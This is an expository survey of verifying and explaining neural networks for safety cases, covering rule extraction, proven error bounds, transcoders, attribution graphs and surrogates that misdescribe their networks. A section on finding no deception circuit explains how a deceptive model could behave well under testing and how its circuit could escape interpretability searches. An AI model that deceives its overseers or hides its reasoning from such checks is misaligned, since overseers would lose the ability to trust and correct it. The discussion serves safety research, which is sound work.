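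A set of rules is consistent if some network could obey all of them at once. "If the object is under 20 m away, brake" and "if the closing speed is under 1 m/s, do not brake" are inconsistent, because both apply to an object 10 m away with a closing speed of 0.5 m/s. A set is exhaustive if it permits at most one output for every input. For most types of rule, Wurm shows that checking a set for either property is at least as hard as checking a rule against a network.

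Rules can be consistent and leave no gaps but still be false of a particular network. For example, "Brake under 20 m, otherwise do not" has both properties but is false of the tiny network above. Rules that engineers have proved for a network are always consistent, because the network satisfies all of them. They may still leave gaps, so engineers should check how much of the hazard region the rules cover.

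Wurm also proves that a finite set of threshold rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network's output is constant. Such rules can confine a varying output to a range, such as 6 to 7 m/s², but they cannot specify it exactly at every input. This matters less for a decision such as whether to brake, because the rules only have to show which side of a threshold the output is on.

### Converting the whole network into rules

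Another approach is to write out everything the network does. Once we know which ReLU units are on, the rest of the network's calculation is a weighted sum of its inputs. A tree can therefore test each unit in turn, and each leaf then contains a simple formula for the output. For the tiny braking network, the result simplifies to three rules:

- If *d* is at least 4*v*, do not brake.
- If *d* is under 4*v* and at least 3, brake.
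- If *d* is under 4*v* and under 3, brake only if *d* + *v* is above 3.75.

These rules match the network on every input. They also reveal a fault that the braking rule does not cover. The network does not brake for an object 2 m away and closing at 1 m/s, although a collision would happen in two seconds.

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass automated this conversion in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), deleting any branch whose conditions contradict each other. They compared the exact trees with trees that a standard algorithm, C5, fitted to the networks' outputs. All the networks had two hidden layers of five units. The table gives averages for three tasks: recognising skin in photographs, detecting forged banknotes and steering a simulated sheepdog. The exact trees always agreed with the network.

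| Task | C5 rules | Conditions per rule | C5 agreement | Exact rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 48 | 2.6 | 91.9% | 29 | 11 |
| Banknotes | 12 | 2.3 | 98.9% | 46 | 11 |
| Sheepdog (driving) | 1,098 | 5.3 | 92.7% | 282 | 9 |

The exact tree sometimes has fewer rules because its conditions can follow sloping boundaries, but each rule is much harder to read. A C5 rule for skin sets limits on the amounts of red, green and blue. The corresponding exact rule has 11 inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of all three colours. The exact tree can be used in proofs, but few people could learn much by reading it.

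Exact trees also grow quickly. A network with *n* hidden units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is 1,024 for ten units and about a million for 20. Many combinations are impossible, especially when there are few inputs. For example, ten straight lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, so a single layer of ten units with two inputs has at most 56 possible combinations. Even so, networks of practical size usually have far too many possible combinations to list.

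The method in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026), developed at the University of York, starts from one input and finds the region around it in which the same units stay on, which avoids listing every region. To explain the network's output, it lists the inequalities that define this region and the network's choice within it, then removes any that the others already imply. For the tiny braking network at 18 m and 6 m/s, the explanation is that *d* is at least 3 and under 4*v*. This is true of every input in the region and needs no surrogate.

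To explain why the network did not choose another output, the method switches units on or off until it finds a region where that output is possible. The explanation is the difference between the two regions. At 18 m and 6 m/s, switching off the first unit gives the sensible answer that the network would not brake if *d* were at least 4*v*. But switching on the second unit also gives a region where the network sometimes does not brake, with *d* under 3. Both regions are one switch away, so the method could return either, although the second requires a much larger change in distance.

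Woods and colleagues describe the method but do not test it on networks or users. They acknowledge that its explanations may be unsatisfying, because larger networks produce more inequalities and each inequality can involve every input. Explaining why the network chose an output takes about one linear program per unit, but explaining why it did not choose another can require searching all 2ⁿ combinations in the worst case.

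### Surrogates with a proven error limit

Woods and colleagues argue that a distilled policy cannot guarantee the safety of the original network, because nothing ensures that it reflects the network accurately. This is true of a surrogate that has only a fidelity score, but not if engineers can prove a limit on how much the two models differ.

Let *f* be the network's numerical output and *g* the surrogate's. Suppose the two differ by at most *e* throughout a region, and the surrogate exceeds a required threshold *T* by more than *e* everywhere in it. Then, for every input in the region,

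*f*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*x*) − *e* > *T*.

Suppose the network must always decelerate at 6 m/s² or more. If the surrogate always decelerates at 7 m/s² or more, and the two never differ by more than 0.8 m/s², then the network always decelerates at 6.2 m/s² or more, which meets the requirement. The previous section used a similar margin with an average difference, which allowed large differences on rare inputs. Here *e* limits every difference. For a yes-or-no output, engineers can apply the argument to the score that the network compares with its threshold.

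*e* is difficult to prove. The largest difference found in tests is not enough, because an untested input could have a larger one. When there are few inputs, engineers can test a fine grid and calculate how much the difference could change between grid points. Suppose they can show from the two models that the difference changes by at most 2 m/s² for each metre of distance and each m/s of closing speed. If the grid spacing is 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, every input is within 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s of a grid point, so the true maximum is at most 0.2 m/s² above the largest difference on the grid.

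A grid covering distances up to 20 m and a 10 m/s range of speeds needs about 20,000 points. With ten inputs and 100 steps for each, it would need 10²⁰ points. Engineers can instead use a verifier to prove the limit, but this is generally as hard as proving the requirement about the network directly. It can still be worthwhile if they have many requirements to check, because they can use the same limit for all of them.

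Another approach builds the error limit into the surrogate. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shrinks a network by merging units that behave alike, and tracks the error this could cause. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If the whole range is on the safe side of a threshold, so is the original output. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and the algorithm splits some of the merged units to narrow the range.

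### Provably sufficient explanations

Bassan and colleagues use these smaller networks to explain individual decisions. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the network's decision, however the other features vary within stated limits. It amounts to a proved rule about inputs near the one being explained.

The worked example is a network with three inputs and two classes. When the second and third inputs are fixed at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 2 stays between 46 and 55, and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient explanation. Merging three hidden units into one widens the ranges to between 31 and 59 for class 2 and between 12 and 28 for class 1. The ranges still do not overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove the result.

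The algorithm then tries to free another input. With only the third input fixed, the merged network gives ranges of 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap and so don't prove that this input is sufficient. After the algorithm splits off one of the merged units again, the ranges are 37–55 and 8–22. These don't overlap, so the third input is sufficient by itself.

On images of traffic signs, using smaller networks cut the average time for an explanation from about 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours. Faster methods test only a sample of variations. One of these, Anchors, took about a second or less per image, but when Bassan and colleagues checked its explanations, only 25% of those for handwritten digits were sufficient, along with 17% for traffic signs and 3% for everyday photographs. A rule that passes a sampling test can therefore easily be false somewhere in the region it describes.

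Earlier methods for proving such explanations scaled poorly beyond a few dozen ReLU units. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports results for a network with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. That network came from research on training networks to be provably robust, so explanations for an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to prove.

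At this size, many checks run out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore put the pixels that the verifier could not settle in a separate group. On average over three images of digits, each with 784 pixels, the verifier proved that about 327 pixels can vary without affecting the decision, found a change that alters the decision for about 207, and could not settle about 249. Each image took about 74 minutes. Computing explanations under an older definition, which does not separate the unsettled pixels, took about four hours per image and found no changes that altered the decision.

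A proof can concentrate on the more dangerous mistakes. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a stop sign. Mistaking it for a 60 km/h sign is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, even if the second mistake takes a smaller change to the image. The method ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards the dangerous answer. It then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change, within a set limit, while the score for "stop" provably stays above the score for "60 km/h".

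This proof is directly relevant to a hazard, but it does not rule out other mistakes. Like all the results in this group, it covers only small changes to one image. A safety engineer needs a claim that covers images of every stop sign the vehicle might encounter, and nobody can define the set of all those images by limits on pixel values.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods so far search through the network's calculation. A person who understands how a network works may be able to prove things about it with much less searching. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

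With four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the transformer on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest possible proof. A shorter one uses the fact that the transformer pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. For each possible largest number, the proof can check only the other numbers that would draw the most attention away from it. This reduces the number of cases, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy, because the worst case is also applied to lists whose other numbers draw less attention away.

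Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. A short proof can therefore test an explanation of how a network works in a way that comparing outputs does not, because the proof will give a poor guarantee if the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important.

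*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on the paper's explanation ran three times faster than checking every pair, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Explanations from earlier papers had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee for these networks.

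The main obstacle is the part of a network that the explanation leaves out. Trained weights follow a simple pattern only approximately, and the remainder looks like noise. Checking this noise number by number would make the proof long, so a short proof has to use a worst-case bound, in which every error pushes the output in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 leftover terms each move a score up or down by 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but the worst-case total is 1. If the right answer's score leads by 0.5, the network is almost always correct, but the proof fails because the worst-case error is larger than the lead.

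The problem gets worse with depth, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If the proof can show only that each layer at most doubles an error, it must allow for an error in the first layer growing 1,024-fold over the next ten layers.

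## Surrogates for the internal computation of language models

The compact proofs described in the previous section cover very small transformers. For full-size language models, researchers more often build surrogates for some of the model's layers and examine those to explain its internal computation. Unlike a decision tree fitted to a network's answers, these surrogates imitate intermediate results as well as final outputs, so they seem better suited to supporting claims about why a model produces its outputs. However, they can match the model's intermediate results while computing them differently.

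### Transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer updates in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

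A transcoder is a surrogate for one MLP. It takes the same input *x* and tries to produce the same output, using a much larger set of units, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc),

TC(*x*) = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec,

where *z* lists the activations of the features. The weights *W*_enc determine what each feature responds to, and *W*_dec what it adds to the output. Training minimises

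‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term penalises differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalises feature activity. Raising λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but worsens the match to the MLP's output.

When several layers repeat the same feature, separate transcoders for each layer produce long chains of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder to shorten these chains. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

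*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ *W*_(k→ℓ) *a*_k, summed over all layers *k* ≤ ℓ,

where *a*_k lists the feature activations in layer *k*. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path through a series of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer.

### Full and local replacement models

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a full replacement model that runs by itself. Its attention stages work as usual, but the transcoder's features supply every MLP output, so an error in one layer alters the input to the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer language model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. They excluded easy cases by choosing prompts that the original completed correctly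 but with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

These figures are far above chance, since a model chooses among thousands of tokens. But a surrogate that gives a different answer from the model half the time is a poor basis for claims about the model's behaviour.

The local replacement model applies to a single prompt. To build it, researchers run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention patterns at their values from that run. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the part of the original's output that the features do not reproduce, so the local model's outputs match the original's exactly.

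The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of fidelity. Suppose a surrogate for the braking network predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² when the network's output is 6.5. Adding an error term of 1.5 makes them agree on that input, but the same method would work for any surrogate, however poor. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve at one point, which may diverge from the curve farther from that point.

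An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local model contribute to its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another, calculated as the first node's activation multiplied by the weight between them. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for the word "Digital" feed features for saying a word's first letter, which feed features for saying "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

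A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by changing a feature's activation in that model. Suppressing the "Digital" features weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local and original models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for links that span few layers than for links that span many.

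### Replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing a computation backwards has to stop there. Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. Both use the absolute sizes of the edges, rescaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1.

The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from whole paths that start at the prompt's tokens and pass only through features. It equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token rather than an error node, if the walk chooses each incoming edge with a probability equal to the edge's rescaled size.

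In a chain of five nodes where each gets 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Real graphs have similar scores. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, and the best averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts. Nearly 40% of the influence on the output therefore came from error nodes, although only about 10% of a typical node's input did.

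The replacement score depends heavily on the length of the paths. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example prompt and average path lengths for another:

| Surrogate | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length (other prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Treating each path as a simple chain gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. If this rough calculation is right, the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mostly because its paths are shorter. Shorter paths are an advantage if the original model also takes few steps, but a surrogate also scores higher when it leaves out steps the model performs.

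Other factors also affect the scores. Zhuo and colleagues compared four transcoders and found that the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rise as conversations get longer, for reasons that are still unclear. A fixed pass mark, such as a replacement score of 0.6, would therefore mean different things for different transcoders and prompts.

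### A transcoder that skips a step

To test whether a surrogate computes its outputs in the same way as a network, it helps to know how the network works. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, therefore set a small network's weights by hand. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

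*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1),

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1),

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1),

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1).

The second layer has one:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1).

If *a* and *c* are true and *b* and *d* are false, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If *c* and *d* are the same, then *g*, *h* and *i* are all 0. So the network evaluates the two XORs first and then combines them.

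Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them were each active for one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four were each active when one of the XORs was false. An attribution graph would show the inputs determining the answer directly, with no contribution from the XORs, although the network's answer depends entirely on *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the second step.

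Neither score would reveal the problem. The reconstruction is perfect, so the error nodes are empty and both scores would be 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The transcoder needs active first-layer features anyway to reproduce *e* to *h*. To produce *i*, it can either activate another feature in the second layer, which adds to the penalty, or have the first-layer features write to the second layer as well. In the *Circuit Tracing* report, the penalty for feature *i* is proportional to

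tanh(κ ‖*W*ᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the feature's activation, κ is a constant and *W*ᵢ joins its output weights for all layers into a single list. If a feature writes equally strongly to *N* layers, the length of this list is √*N* times what it would be for one layer. Writing to four layers therefore doubles the length, whereas four separate features would incur four penalties. The tanh function also levels off, so for a feature that is already strongly active, the extra cost is close to zero.

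Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the weights for each layer separately, which would remove the √*N* discount. One researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The evidence that transcoders skip steps in real language models is indirect, because nobody set those models' weights by hand. If transcoders do skip steps, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early features. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer.

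They also drew attribution graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that others had trained. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the output. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the model. We would expect both patterns if the cross-layer transcoder were skipping steps. But contributions would also be concentrated in early layers if it were correctly merging duplicates of one feature, as Anthropic designed cross-layer transcoders to do.

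The pattern is also weaker in newer work. In the best-scoring Qwen3-8B transcoder, the middle layers had the most active features, peaking at about 14 per token in layer 16. Some early layers had more active features than their difficulty would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues consider the extra features in early layers consistent with the theory that writing to later layers takes few resources.

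One comparison on Gemma 2 produced two different explanations of the same behaviour. The model has memorised a common software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working with features for words related to selling. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

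The suppression experiment supports the per-layer account, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which account is right. The difference could matter in practice, because someone who believed the model was only reciting the licence would not expect the same features to affect an unfamiliar text. The features did affect a licence the researchers had made up.

Goodfire's study of GPT-2 supports a similar conclusion. Earlier researchers had found neurons that help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and these neurons work across many starting years. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder also found features that favour larger numbers. But one of them contributed only when the starting year was 11, so it looked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers.

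### Whether a skipped step matters

One reader of the XOR result objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and asked Lange and colleagues to show such inputs, for example by trying values other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues thought this was an interesting test but replied that a faithful explanation must do more than predict outputs correctly. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one model works would be false of the other.

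For the XOR network, we can construct a lookup table that fails the reader's test. Consider the one-step formula

*i* = Σ ReLU(±(*a* − *b*) ± (*c* − *d*) − 3),

which adds up four terms, one for each combination of signs. It gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. Now let *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = *d* = 1. In the original network, *e* is 2 and *i* is 1. In the formula, two terms are ReLU(3 − 3) and two are ReLU(−3 − 3), so *i* is 0. The trained transcoder's weights are different from these, but the example shows that a surrogate can be perfect on every input used to train it and still fail just outside that range.

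The reader's objection is mostly right in a safety case, because engineers want to know a model's reasons mainly to predict what it will do on untested inputs. But they may also want to alter the model. Deleting the neuron that computes *i* destroys the network's answer, but the transcoder's account omits the second layer's use of *e* to *h* entirely. A monitor for a dangerous intermediate step would also be useless if the surrogate omitted that step.

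### Memorised examples

A transcoder for a single layer can also use a different mechanism from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note published in August of that year, uses a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ).

When the training inputs were random, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responded to *p* as a whole and produced *p* as its output. The transcoder had memorised *p*, which the original layer does not treat specially.

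This happens because the transcoder would otherwise need three active features to reproduce *p*, and the new feature reproduces it alone. The effect requires both repeated data and a sparsity penalty. Training text for language models contains many repeated passages, including software licences, so the same effect may have contributed to the memorisation account for Gemma 2.

The memorised feature fits *p* but responds incorrectly to small changes. Suppose its activation is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), which is 1 at *p*. If *x*₁ falls to 0.7, the activation also falls to 0.7, and the feature contributes less to all three outputs, whereas in the original layer only the first output changes.

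Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Matching it removed the memorised feature, although some other features were still slightly distorted. Olah describes the results as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where neurons shared between features would add noise to the Jacobian.

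### Features that are neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used the Jacobian to examine real transcoders and found that many features closely copy a single MLP neuron, in both what they respond to and what they write. In the Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of all features in the later layers, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were similarly overrepresented among active features across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

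The remaining features had a much weaker connection to the original model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone accounted for all of that similarity, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. The remaining features were also less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a new random starting point. Even with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run.

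The other features may still have value. Transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses these features. Their tests also cover only small changes to the input. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, which fits the concerns about skipped steps.

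The instability between training runs is a practical problem for safety work. Suppose reviewers find a feature that seems to represent an intention to mislead. If it disappears when they retrain the transcoder, it may be better evidence about the transcoder than about the model. Likewise, if they find no such feature, a transcoder trained from different random initial weights might have had one.

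### After the model changes

Developers often modify a model after someone has trained a transcoder on it. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) tested the effect of such changes by editing individual facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Friedman and Song then used the transcoder trained on the original model to draw attribution graphs for the edited one.

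On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 (the median over 20 edits), while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Friedman and Song infer that the error nodes had absorbed what the features could no longer represent. For example, suppose the five nodes in a chain receive no input from error nodes, and then the node nearest the prompt starts to get 30% of its input from one. Completeness falls only from 1 to 0.94 because the other four nodes are unaffected, but replacement falls from 1 to 0.7 because every path passes through that node.

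Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects, so a developer who checked an old transcoder on general text would probably not notice that it was now worst at explaining the behaviour that had changed. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

### Finding no deception circuit

Developers look for deception inside a model because a deceptive model might behave well whenever anyone tests it. A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce some behaviour. Suppose a developer draws attribution graphs for 500 prompts, finds no features that appear to represent deceiving the user, and claims in a safety case that the model has no deception circuit. The model could still have one, which could be missing from the graphs for many reasons.

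The computation behind an unsafe behaviour could be in the error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders tend to do badly on unusual text like this, and unusual behaviour may be most likely on such text.

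The crucial step could also happen in the attention patterns, which the graphs take as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. A graph of a deceptive answer could similarly show where the model got the false statement but not why the model chose it.

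Graphs also normally leave out inactive features. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress the features for saying that it cannot answer a question. If a model deceived users by suppressing an honest answer, the suppressed features would normally be missing from the graph. A cross-layer transcoder could also merge the deceptive step into a direct link from prompt to output, as in the XOR example. Even a perfect graph describes only one prompt, so 500 graphs reveal little about a circuit that becomes active in other situations.

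How much the negative result is worth depends on how likely the search was to find a circuit if there was one. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a deception circuit, and that the search never raises false alarms. The probability after finding nothing is

0.1 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.1*s*),

where *s* is the chance that the search would detect an existing circuit.

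| Chance of detecting an existing circuit | Probability of a circuit after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Neither the replacement score nor the completeness score estimates *s*. A score of 0.617 means that features carry about 62% of the influence on the output for a set of prompts, not that reviewers would find 62% of deception circuits. To estimate *s*, developers could train deceptive behaviour into some copies of the model, give reviewers all the copies without revealing which are deceptive, and count how many of the deceptive ones they identify. This estimate could still be too high if planted circuits are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

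As with simpler surrogates, reviewers can check a positive finding more easily than a negative one, because they can suppress the suspicious feature in the original model and see whether the behaviour changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires this kind of intervention for the strongest claims about what a feature does.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Without an estimate of *s*, the developer can claim only that reviewers recognised no deceptive features among those active on the 500 prompts. To claim that the model has no deception circuit, the developer would need separate evidence about the error nodes, the attention patterns, the inactive features and the prompts that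 nobody examined.

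## Explanations that turned out to misdescribe the model

The XOR transcoder in the previous section misdescribed its network even though it matched the network's output on every input. Other explanations have failed more visibly, because the simplified model's outputs diverged from the network's when the inputs changed.

### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The first of its two layers seems to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second uses this depth to find the match.

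Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer. At each position, attention compares a list of 32 numbers with similar lists for earlier positions and takes most of its information from the best match. The researchers kept only the directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences, a common way to make a network's internal states easy to plot. With just four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it disagreed with the original much more often, even though the original was still almost always right.

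The strongest directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are often enough to find the match in a simple sequence. In harder sequences, the network also relies on weaker directions, which the simplification removes. Someone who judged the network by the simplified model would therefore have underestimated it.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The original network spreads its attention over several brackets, so Friedman and colleagues built a version that attends only to the best match. This version was faithful on new arrangements, but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those, and the simplified version did slightly better. The original sometimes erred when it attended most to the correct bracket but also to others, which the simplified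 version ignores. This kind of error is worse for a safety argument because the simplified model lacks a weakness that the network has.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. (A head is one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel in a layer.) On characters the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it less often for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. The gap was largest for one head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the function. Simplifying that head cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

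The gap did not always appear. Agreement was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The networks were also tiny by current standards. But each experiment simplified only one component, and simplifying many at once could widen the gap.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a good score can hide such a gap until the mix of inputs changes. A surrogate for the braking network can be wrong throughout a hazard region containing 0.5% of inputs and still have a fidelity of 99.5%. Suppose the vehicle moves to a busier city, where 10% of its inputs come only from the hazard region and the other 90% follow the original mix. Fidelity falls to about 89.6%, although neither the network nor the surrogate has changed.

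### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, later studied whether examining a network's internals can predict how it will treat unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training sequence was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by counting.

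Sequences such as "())(" distinguish the nesting rule from the counting rule, because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, but on these new ones some followed the nesting rule, some followed the counting rule, and a third group judged each sequence by its first symbol alone. The third group cannot have relied on the first-symbol rule for familiar sequences, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. So even a perfect account of what this group did on familiar sequences would have been wrong about the new ones.

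Li and colleagues could usually predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on familiar sequences. Networks with a head that tracked where the nesting went wrong tended to follow the nesting rule. The most common type of these heads did not carry out the nesting check, although that would be the obvious explanation. When Li and colleagues forced networks with such heads to spread their attention evenly, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely, so the attention pattern had been interfering with the rule it reliably predicted.

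The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar inputs by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Its effects on familiar and new inputs were weakly correlated (0.24). Engineers who test an explanation by disabling a component therefore need to do so on the kinds of input their claim covers.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, report a more hopeful result for language models. They tried to predict whether a model's output would be correct in tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. On new kinds of input, features that played a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their role.

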